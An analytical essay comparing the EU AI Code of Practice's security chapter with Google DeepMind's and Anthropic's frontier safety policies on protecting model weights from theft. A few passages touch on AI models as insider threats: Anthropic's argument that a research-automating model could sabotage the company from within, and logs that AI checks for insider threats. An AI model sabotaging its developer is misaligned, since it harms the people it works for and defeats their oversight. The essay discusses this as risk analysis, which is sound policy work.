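
The second draft is the more revealing comparison, because it fixed both a level and a list of controls.

| Point | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named level | RAND SL3 benchmark, with SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects attacks by states | None; RAND's report is an example of guidance |
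| Outside attacker | "Highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors" | About ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million |
| Insiders | Covered but not defined in the commitment | Defined to include senior staff, infiltrators, AI models and accidental leaks |
| Assets | Unreleased weights and related assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights | Models and their physical infrastructure; the specific controls concern weights |
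| Models weaker than an open one | Covered | Exempt |
| Dedicated storage devices | Required | Not mentioned |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Numerical targets | Controls on 100 per cent of access points and copies | None |
| Technical standards | Protections must be in line with named standards | The company reports how far it aligns with relevant ones |
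| Controls kept almost unchanged | Register of storage locations, alerts on copying, decryption only into temporary memory, limits on physical access, background checks, insider-threat training | The same, unless the company justifies an alternative |

The last row covers much of a security team's work. The final Code also adds controls that the second draft lacked, including sandboxes (isolated environments that keep a model from reaching the rest of the network) and checks for tampering with training data. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for audits of access permissions "on a regular basis", and the final text requires a check at least every six months.

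Much of the floor on controls therefore remains, although companies can substitute equivalents. But some SL3 controls disappeared along with the label. RAND's SL3 list includes sign-off by several people and two independent layers of security, and Appendix 4 contains neither. A company might need both to stop a corrupt administrator, but it would have to decide that itself.

The drafters also stopped requiring companies to protect algorithmic insights, meaning unpublished ideas about how to build and train models. The phrase "associated assets" remains in a glossary definition of stolen weights, but no control in Appendix 4 is aimed at those assets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that insights are hard to regulate because they are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which encrypting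 files or counting copies does little to prevent. But RAND also warned that losing such insights could, in some cases, lower the barriers to dangerous AI capabilities. It identified 44 methods of attack and proposed five security levels for insights alone. Leaving insights out probably made the duty easier to check, but it also means the duty doesn't cover the theft of methods for building a model.

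### METR's example of a framework

In August 2025 METR rewrote its example framework to fit the final Code. The passage on the Security Goal follows Measure 6.1 closely and then leaves a space for the developer to describe its own goal. Elsewhere METR used RAND's levels to make the requirements concrete. The imaginary developer must reach SL3 before it develops a model that could do any of the following:

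- solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours;
- give non-experts expert-level guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people;
- complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than double the speed of machine learning researchers.

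This is a workable way to write a goal that outsiders can test, because a measurable capability triggers a named level. Before training a model, the developer still has to forecast what it will be able to do. METR also warned that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the protections might not be sufficient for them.

METR's version for the third draft required at least SL4 for a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The August version requires SL3 "or higher" for a model that more than doubles the speed of researchers. These triggers aren't identical, since researchers could work twice as fast without doubling the pace of progress, and METR may have considered SL4 out of reach. Still, the template became less demanding after the drafters removed the common level, and a company looking for a template to copy would notice the change.

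### Two hypothetical companies

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model that can give an untrained person substantial help with making a biological weapon. No downloadable model is as capable. In its Security Goal, Alder names organised criminals and skilled, malicious insiders, while Birch names outsiders with little money and careless employees.

Birch's goal fails at the first step because the outsiders it covers are weaker than the ten professionals described in the glossary. It also covers only careless insiders, while the definition of insider threats is mostly about hostile operations. The AI Office could therefore reject the goal without discussing risk.

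Even if the Office overlooked this, Birch would have to do much of what Alder does. Appendix 4 applies whatever the goal, so both companies must run background checks, keep a register of every copy of the weights, isolate their models in sandboxes and have a security team watch for intruders. They would differ in the controls Alder adds and in those that apply "as appropriate". Alder would struggle to stop a corrupt administrator without requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. It also needs skilled testers to attack its systems often. Birch could skip the second approval and argue that an occasional test is appropriate for the attackers it has in mind.

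Birch would also find its Model Report easier to write. Alder has to explain why ten professionals would fail after months of trying, and its own test results may make that difficult. Birch only has to show that it can keep out amateurs and catch mistakes. If it compares itself with RAND's levels, it might report that it meets SL2 and has no plans for SL3.

Commitment 4 sets out the test of acceptable risk. Each company defines tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It adds a safety margin that allows for, among other things, attackers getting around its protections. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

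Birch would therefore have to explain why the world can tolerate a competent gang stealing a model that helps people make biological weapons. It can't rely on filters and refusals, because a thief can remove them. It also can't easily leave the subject out, because the Code lists vulnerability to theft as a potential source of systemic risk. It would have to argue that no such gang will try or that the stolen model wouldn't help much, and both are difficult to argue honestly.

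But Birch also writes the criteria. It could define its tier for dangerous biology so narrowly that only a model able to guide a novice through every step would reach it, place its own model just below and conclude that theft would be tolerable. Alder might set a lower threshold for an equally capable model. The criteria must be appropriate and justified, so the AI Office can object. Independent evaluators will normally have tested what the model can do, but their results don't determine where Birch should have set the threshold. The AI Office will catch the weak goal under Commitment 4 only if somebody there knows enough about biological risk to dispute Birch's tiers.

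Birch could instead copy the glossary's definitions into its goal, which would then read much like Alder's. Suppose a competent gang has a 2 per cent chance of stealing Alder's weights in one operation and a 20 per cent chance of stealing Birch's. Over five independent attempts on each company, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent for Alder and 67 per cent for Birch. Both companies could truthfully write that they intend to stop such gangs, and the Code contains no figure that would distinguish them. The AI Office would have to find the difference in the companies' explanations of how their protections meet the goal, and in outside reviews, if Birch has commissioned any.

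### Proportionate or weaker?

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* treated a measure as proportionate if it was suitable for its purpose, necessary for it and not excessively burdensome. The best argument for the change is that the final text meets these conditions more easily than requiring SL3 of every company would. SL3 isn't suitable for a model that foreign intelligence services want, whereas a Security Goal has to reflect the model's capabilities and the attackers the company expects. Protection isn't necessary where a thief could download a better model, and the exemption covers that case. Companies can reduce the burden by replacing controls that don't suit them and phasing in the rest, but they still have to defend against a well-funded criminal gang. On this view, the drafters lost little by replacing an American research organisation's label with a European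 definition of nearly the same attacker.

The exemption also supports the case for a fixed minimum, because once the drafters had exempted the models least worth stealing, they could have kept SL3 for the others. They also had reason to think that the others would be few. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, but they proposed that the Commission respond by narrowing the category, for instance by raising the threshold. A narrower category would have made a common security level easier to defend.

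Critics can also point to what the company now decides first: how skilled its insiders are, whether states are interested in its model, how often its defences may fail, how much risk is acceptable and whether its own experts are good enough to do without outside reviewers. In the drafts, proportionality called for stricter measures where severe harm was possible but uncertain. In the final text, the recital on proportionality is mostly about how closely companies should examine risks and how much detail they should report. Samwald and colleagues moved uncertainty to a separate recital on the precautionary principle, which they applied to identifying risks and not to the strength of the protection.

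The second case seems stronger, more because of what companies have to prove than because of which attackers they have to defend against. Against outside criminals, the final Code requires companies to set a goal about as high as SL3. But it doesn't specify how well the defences must work, and a company confident in its own experts can avoid the outside review that would show whether they do. A regulator can reject a goal that is openly too low, but will find it much harder to act when the goal is acceptable and the defences are poor.

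The AI Office could fix some of these problems without amending the Code. Signatories accept that they should read the chapter together with the Office's guidance, and the chairs urged the Office to keep issuing advice on how to comply. The Office could specify how capable an insider companies should plan for, and what test results would count as evidence that a ten-person gang would probably fail. The chairs also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, in which case the first review would be in mid-2027.

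## Google DeepMind: security levels that depend on what rivals do

Google signed the whole Code, so it has to set a Security Goal for its Gemini models. Its published goals are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. Version 3.1, released on 17 April, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, but Google apparently has not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review for frontierrisk by a member of the research organisation GovAI. The Framework is therefore the best public guide to what Google tells the AI Office, though Google's Model Reports may be more specific.

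### Thresholds and levels

Google works out how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. It calls each of these minimums a Critical Capability Level. There are five, and Google recommends a security level for each. The security levels are numbered on RAND's scale, except for level 2+, which is Google's own. Level 2+ consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

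| What the model can do | Level | Reason for strong security | Reason against going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model | Defenders can automate too, and society can adapt; costs to innovation |
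| Change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ | Not stated | The harm would be slower, and society can defend itself; costs to innovation |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models | The speed-up would come from whole systems, not just the weights; costs to innovation |
| Fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities | None; Google accepts "substantial innovation costs" |

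Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each of these points, so that it can prepare before a model reaches them. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported in October 2026 that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the cyber threshold and the biological part of the weapons threshold. Level 3 seems further off, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated.

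This is a fairly pure form of proportionality, and most of the reasoning is sensible. A model that helps with cyberattacks also helps defenders, so its theft does less net harm than the theft of a model that helps only attackers.

The reasoning about weapons is weaker, because the person who steals a model needn't be the one who uses it. Google argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to have the skill to steal it, at least not the skill of RAND's third category of attacker, which includes cybercrime syndicates. But a syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could post them online, and people with few resources could then use them.

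### Level 2+ and the Code's minimum

Level 2+ is new. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommended level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Level 2 does not cover threats from insiders or well-funded criminal gangs, so a company that aimed only for it would have fallen short of Measure 6.1.

Google raised the level in April 2026, less than four months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Its examples of level 2+ measures include background checks, isolated environments for untrusted inputs and checks for tampering with training data, all of which also appear in the Code's Appendix 4. The change log gives the purpose as protection "against non-state actors and insider threats" and doesn't mention the Code. Google may have had other reasons, such as growing concern about insiders, but the timing suggests that the minimum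 in the Code's glossary prompted Google, one of the largest signatories, to raise its level.

It did not move Google to SL3, the level in the drafts. Level 2+ concerns much the same attackers as SL3, but Google promises less. Under RAND's definition, a system at SL3 can probably stop such attackers, while Google describes the extra measures at level 2+ as "designed to address risks" from them. Google indicates that level 3 would add measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Level 2+ may therefore not require a second person to approve access, a safeguard that helps to stop a corrupt administrator.

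If a model reaches none of Google's thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable and recommends no particular security level. The Code's minimum still applies to such a model if it has systemic risk and isn't exempt. In practice the difference may be small, because Google protects all its models to some extent and notes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

### "Generally aligned" with RAND

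A footnote qualifies Google's apparent commitments to meet RAND's levels. Each level means controls "generally aligned" with the RAND level of the same number, and Google adds that it is referring to RAND's goals and principles, not the benchmarks. The qualification dates from version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, and remains in version 3.1.

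Google has a respectable reason for the wording "generally aligned". It quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime, and the Code's drafters also moved from a benchmark to a goal in their third draft. But they set a minimum by writing "meet at least", whereas "generally aligned" has no clear lower limit. If Google left out half of RAND's measures for SL3, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had found better ones or merely done less.

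Google uses penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into its infrastructure, and the results could settle that question. But the Framework doesn't commit Google to publishing them or set a score that would count as failure. When a model has reached a critical threshold, Google's assessment of the safeguards for the model's use must include a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google doesn't require a safety case for the security of the model's weights.

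One of the thresholds has also become vaguer. In version 2.0, Google's example of acceleration that calls for level 3 was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Since version 3.0, the test has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number. METR's example framework, by contrast, used a doubling as a trigger.

### When rivals are less secure

Google recommends level 4 for a model that can automate AI research, but adds a second qualification, emphasising that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt that level. It also believes all its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

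In version 2.0 Google went further and warned that its own adoption of the Framework "may depend" on whether others adopted similar protocols. It removed that sentence in version 3.0, but it still hasn't promised to reach level 4 alone. It also hasn't defined which developers make up the field. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese.

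A less prominent provision gives rivals more influence over what Google does. Google may accept a model's risk without reaching the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. If all developers used this test, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others. Google may also lower a recommendation if similar models are publicly available with weaker security. Version 2.0 instead made the comparison with widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, so the test now depends on what competitors do rather than on evidence of harm.

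Whether Google is right that one company's security does little good alone depends on how thieves behave. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a serious attempt to steal one succeeds 40 per cent of the time against weak security and 10 per cent against strong security. If thieves try only the easier target, the chance of a theft stays at 40 per cent until both companies improve, and then falls to 10. If thieves make independent attempts on both, one company's improvement is worth quite a lot even alone, because it cuts the chance of at least one theft from 64 per cent to 46. That chance falls to 19 per cent when both improve.

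The argument also assumes that the models are equally capable. The first company to automate AI research would have something that thieves couldn't get anywhere else, so its security would matter most before others caught up. This counts against making level 4 conditional on the whole field adopting it. Google could reply that if level 4 slows its research, a less careful competitor will take the lead, and then the most dangerous weights will be the worst protected. This serious reply is a reason to want a common rule.

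Google has asked for something like a fixed minimum. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published between the second and third drafts of the Code, called security "a collective-action problem" and urged developers to speed up work on common industry standards. Such standards needn't be law, and Google was not endorsing SL3 for everyone. At the time it recommended only SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, below the minimum the drafters were proposing.

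### A two-company example

A collective-action problem is one in which each party does better by holding back, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. Take two invented companies, Cedar and Elm, with equally capable models. Strong security costs a company €40 million a year more than weak security, counting staff, equipment and slower research. Each company that adopts it spares both companies €30 million a year in expected losses, because a theft from either could create a new competitor or lead to a disaster that brings restrictions on both. Measured against both having weak security, the yearly results in millions of euros are:

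| | Elm chooses strong | Elm chooses weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar chooses strong** | Cedar +20, Elm +20 | Cedar −10, Elm +30 |
| **Cedar chooses weak** | Cedar +30, Elm −10 | Cedar 0, Elm 0 |

If Elm has strong security, Cedar earns 30 with weak security and only 20 with strong. If Elm has weak security, Cedar earns nothing with weak security and loses 10 with strong. Cedar therefore does better with weak security in both cases, and so does Elm. Both end up with nothing, although each would earn 20 if both had strong security.

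Self-defined goals don't solve this, because each company can set a modest goal and meet it. A private agreement might, since the companies deal with each other year after year and could retaliate against any that cheated. But they would have to notice the cheating, and outsiders can't easily see how well a company protects its weights.

A common minimum changes the companies' choice by penalizing weak security. Each company is €10 million better off with weak security than with strong security, whatever the other does, so an expected penalty above €10 million makes strong security the better choice for both. If the regulator detects one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed €50 million. If nobody can check whether companies meet the minimum, it doesn't change their choice, however strict it is.

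The dilemma arises only because strong security costs €40 million, which is more than the €30 million it saves the company that pays for it but less than the €60 million it saves the two companies together. If theft would cost Cedar alone more than €40 million, Cedar would protect its weights without being told to. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so much of what they already do is probably in their own interest. The dilemma is more likely at the higher security levels, where costs rise and much of the benefit goes to others.

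The table also leaves out effects on the public. If a stolen model could help someone cause a disaster, strong security might be worth it for society even if both companies would rather do without it. This argument for a minimum applies whether or not the companies compete.

### Outsiders and open models

If a third company, Fir, has an equally capable model, weak security and no duty to follow the floor, some thieves will turn to it instead. Strong security at either Cedar or Elm might then save those two companies only €15 million each. If the floor makes both strong, each gains €30 million and pays €40 million, so each is €10 million worse off than with no floor. Fir can also put the money it saves on security into research and overtake them.

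The floor might still be worthwhile for the public. Suppose each company's strong security would prevent €50 million in expected harm to the public without Fir, but only €25 million with Fir. If Cedar and Elm both have strong security, the benefits total €110 million, with €60 million going to the two companies and €50 million to the public, and the cost is €80 million. But Cedar and Elm have good reason to oppose the rule or, if it is in a voluntary code, not to sign.

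An equally capable open model does more to weaken the case for the floor. Anyone can download it, so strong security at Cedar and Elm prevents almost no misuse, and the floor costs them €40 million each for very little benefit. The Code's exemption doesn't quite cover this situation, because it applies only if the company's model is inferior to an open one, so a model that is exactly as good still needs protection.

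A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must still provide adequate security under the AI Act for any systemic-risk model it offers in Europe. Fir is more like a developer that doesn't offer its model there at all. European rules don't apply to such a developer, so a European minimum works best while the companies it covers are clearly ahead of everyone else.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body for all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes a plan in which developers would at first submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release, and review could later become mandatory. The plan centres on testing models' capabilities, but a rule on protecting weights would need to apply as widely to avoid the problem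 of Fir. An American body would have trouble imposing either requirement on a Chinese developer that didn't want access to the American market.

### The cost to small companies

A fixed minimum can also harm competition. If strong security costs €40 million a year whatever a company's size, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €40 billion and 40 per cent for one that earns €100 million. Google already has security teams and infrastructure that serve its other products, while a start-up has to build or rent them. A strict minimum could therefore keep newcomers out, so there is reason to be somewhat suspicious when a large company calls for common standards.

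The size of this effect depends on how burdensome the security measures actually are. Google cites costs to innovation at four of its five thresholds but neither quantifies nor explains them. Slower research is presumably a large part, since researchers get less done when they need a colleague's approval to access the weights or must work on an isolated network. This slowdown may affect a start-up with 30 researchers less than a company with thousands, so the burden on small companies may not be heavier in every respect.

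The final Code gives small companies little relief beyond the shorter Model Reports that Samwald and colleagues allow them. The exemption for models less capable than the best open model probably helps newcomers more, because a start-up with weaker models needs serious security only as they catch up.

Defenders of a floor can also reply that it would affect few small companies. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs estimate that 5 to 15 providers are covered, which supports this reply. A company that can pay for a training run above the AI Act's threshold is seldom tiny, and a large security budget seems less excessive next to the cost of such a run.

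This reply is sound now but may not stay so, because computing gets cheaper while the cost of a security team stays about the same. There may also be few covered companies partly because entry is already so expensive, in which case another fixed cost would matter.

Exempting small companies from the floor would bring back the problem of Fir. If a start-up's model is as capable as Cedar's, thieves will target the start-up instead, and Cedar's spending on security will achieve less. Subsidies, shared security services or a longer transition would help small companies meet the floor without creating an easy target. Raising the computing threshold, as the chairs suggested, would also exempt most newcomers until their models were worth stealing.

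## Anthropic: a company revises the standard it set for itself

Google's security levels depend partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, moved in the same direction in 2026, after promising for more than two years to act regardless of its competitors. It published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, fourteen months before the first draft of the Code, and has since replaced it eight times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a log of the changes, so it is an unusually good record of how a security goal changes when its author can rewrite it.

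### Nine versions

Until 2026 Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The ASL numbers don't match RAND's security levels (SLs), although ASL-3 and SL3 were originally meant to defend against much the same attackers.

In the first version, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal an ASL-3 model and that states could do so only at significant expense. Later versions changed the attackers, the trigger and the consequences of falling short:

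| Version | Attackers ASL-3 should stop | Explicit exclusions | Trigger for ASL-3 | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers; states should face significant expense | No list | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Pause training or delay release |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state attacks | States that target Anthropic, including through insiders; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
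| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Same | Adds the ability to automate entry-level AI research | Same |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same, except for most insiders with a route to the weights | Adds all "sophisticated" insiders | Same | Same |
| 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3 protections or better | No new list | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Publish the gap; a promised delay only in certain competitive situations |

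Most of the changes in version 2.0 look like corrections. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to replicate and survive on its own as a trigger for ASL-3, but concluded that the abilities it had in mind didn't call for such strong safeguards. It replaced detailed lists of safeguards with the outcomes they should achieve, as the Code's drafters did five months later. It also stopped requiring ASL-2 security to prevent distillation (training a copycat model on another model's answers), because models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to justify the requirement.

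The new policy also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, a change that is harder to classify. Anthropic's explanation, that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, is plausible. But the company had also completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, which outsiders know only because Anthropic admitted it.

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic recorded this in the policy's change log, but the summary on its website covers only that version's additions and clarifications. Obsolete reported the dropped promise in May 2025 in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, then clarified that Anthropic did discuss it in a marked-up copy linked from the site.

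### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 passed the weapons threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, partly so that it could start improving them before it needed them. But since version 2.0, the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Because Anthropic was uncertain about Opus 4, it had little choice but to activate the safeguards if it wanted to release the model.

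Version 2.2 changed only a footnote. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, and it defined "sophisticated" insiders as those who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request such access for a limited time, regardless of their skill. ASL-3 still covered theft by someone in the sales department, but not by the engineers who were best placed to steal a model.

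Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a separate reason for each of the dangers behind ASL-3. It argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats all of a model's refusals) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. It also argued that the danger from a model that can automate junior research work is mainly that the model could sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

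The argument about weapons has some force, because anyone on the internet can look for a jailbreak. But an employee could still post the weights online, and Anthropic can't reverse a leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument also depends on how many employees "few" means, and Anthropic's change log contains no figures. If each person with access has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft is about 0.5 per cent with 50 such people and about 5 per cent with 500.

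The timing drew the sharpest criticism. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's view of the weapons risk, but thought security very important for models that can automate AI research. Google recommends level 3 for such models because a thief could use one to build something more powerful, which supports Greenblatt's view. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before it changed the footnote.

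Anthropic had been planning defences against these insiders. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included approval by several people for access to the weights, an insider threat programme, fake weights as bait and simulated insider attacks. Anthropic may have continued this work while giving up the claim that it could stop a determined engineer. That would be an honest reason to narrow the goal, but Anthropic gave a different reason in the change log.

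The exclusion might also extend beyond Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that weights are only as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those companies. ASL-3 covers the cloud companies' engineers if they count as outside vendors but not if they count as sophisticated insiders. Counting them as insiders would therefore make the promise easier to keep. Anthropic could choose either reading without changing the policy's text, and the choice could affect hundreds of people.

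### The 2026 split between plans and recommendations

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Since version 3.0, the policy has set out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

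For the theft of weights, version 3.4 compares as follows:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that theft won't help individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe; precautions against opportunistic theft |
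| Replace the rare experts needed to make novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | The same argument for well-resourced groups; security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research into security against the best-resourced attackers; central logs that AI checks for insider threats | The same argument for groups backed by leading states, and for insiders up to the chief executive; security roughly at SL4 |

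In the last row, where the danger is greatest, Anthropic promises research and monitoring but no level of security. Even the recommended level looks low. It is meant to defend against teams backed by the leading states. A model that can automate AI research would surely be a top priority for them, and defending against such an effort calls for SL5 on RAND's scale.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. One was the collective-action problem that Google had also raised, and another was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, and even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate. It added that a single company might find the strictest safeguards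 impossible, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

The RAND quotation does not fully support Anthropic's case, because it concerns SL5 and the industry recommendation is SL4. METR's 2025 statement that measures for SL4 didn't exist yet either is better support, but it describes the field at that time, and the field changes quickly. Neither source shows that Anthropic couldn't have promised SL3, including protection against its own engineers.

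Anthropic considered keeping its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but decided that this would undermine the policy's spirit. Critics gave it some credit for being open. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but still held that it had broken promises people had relied on. In a follow-up, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Other critics thought Anthropic's mistake was making the old promises about ASL-4 at all, because they had never been achievable.

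Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. It makes no such promise when several companies are close together and some are careless, the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

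### Better understanding, or a goal too hard to meet?

Anthropic's own account mostly explains why it rewrote its standard in 2026. The company said that the higher goals were very hard to meet alone. It didn't claim to have found that the risk was lower, and it described continuing uncertainty when discussing the biology tests. The Code's drafters treated uncertainty about severe harm as a reason for stricter measures, whereas Anthropic found that such uncertainty weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.

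The reason for the insider exclusion is harder to establish. Anthropic said the exclusion reflected the risk, but critics suspected that it reflected the deadline. The most useful evidence would be an internal assessment, dated before 14 May 2025, of whether Anthropic could stop an engineer with access to the weights from stealing them. If it could, or nearly could, then it didn't exclude insiders because they were too hard to stop, but if the controls it had planned in October 2024 were unfinished, that probably was the reason. The results of a simulated insider attack from that spring would be almost as useful. It would also help to know whether Anthropic had learned anything new about the danger since October 2024, when it had kept most insiders in scope.

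The public evidence suggests that Anthropic lowered the standard because it was difficult to meet, rather than because the company had changed its mind about the risk. The change log cites no new finding, and Anthropic could have made both of its arguments seven months earlier. If it had only changed its mind, it could have announced that well before it needed the lower standard. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because companies examine their threat models most closely just before a launch.

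Anthropic now acknowledges the problem. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades in public, and it says it will strive not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals. One of them, from February 2026, was to build an internal method that matched all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, specified how it would make the comparison and expressed "moderate confidence" of success. In October, it reported that it had met the goal.

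If Anthropic had written its insider goal this way, outsiders could interpret a later retreat much more easily, because they would know how confident the company had been and what it had meant by success. But not every goal on the Roadmap was so demanding. One security goal was to launch research projects on unconventional defences, which Anthropic had done by 2 April, though launching a project doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

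### Moving the trigger, and raising the goal

A company can also weaken a security goal by changing when it applies. With version 3.4 in July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the trigger for its strictest recommendations. The trigger includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Version 3.4 specifies that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

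This didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private August risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By its own recommendation, a developer in that position probably needs security at roughly SL4. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

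Twenty days later, Anthropic tightened the security and safety requirements it must meet before training its next generation of models and postponed training by at least six weeks, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

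Anthropic changed its requirements within weeks, faster than any code could have. The chairs of the European Code, for example, suggested reviewing their chapter about every two years. But Anthropic's decision is as discretionary as the earlier ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) seems to accept that this isn't enough, since he proposes legislation to make risk assessments, testing and auditing compulsory.

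### What the Code's rules on updates would catch

The Code lets signatories revise their Frameworks, but each update needs a version number, a date and a change log explaining how and why the Framework changed. Signatories must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. At least once every 12 months, they must also assess whether their Framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and describe any lapses.

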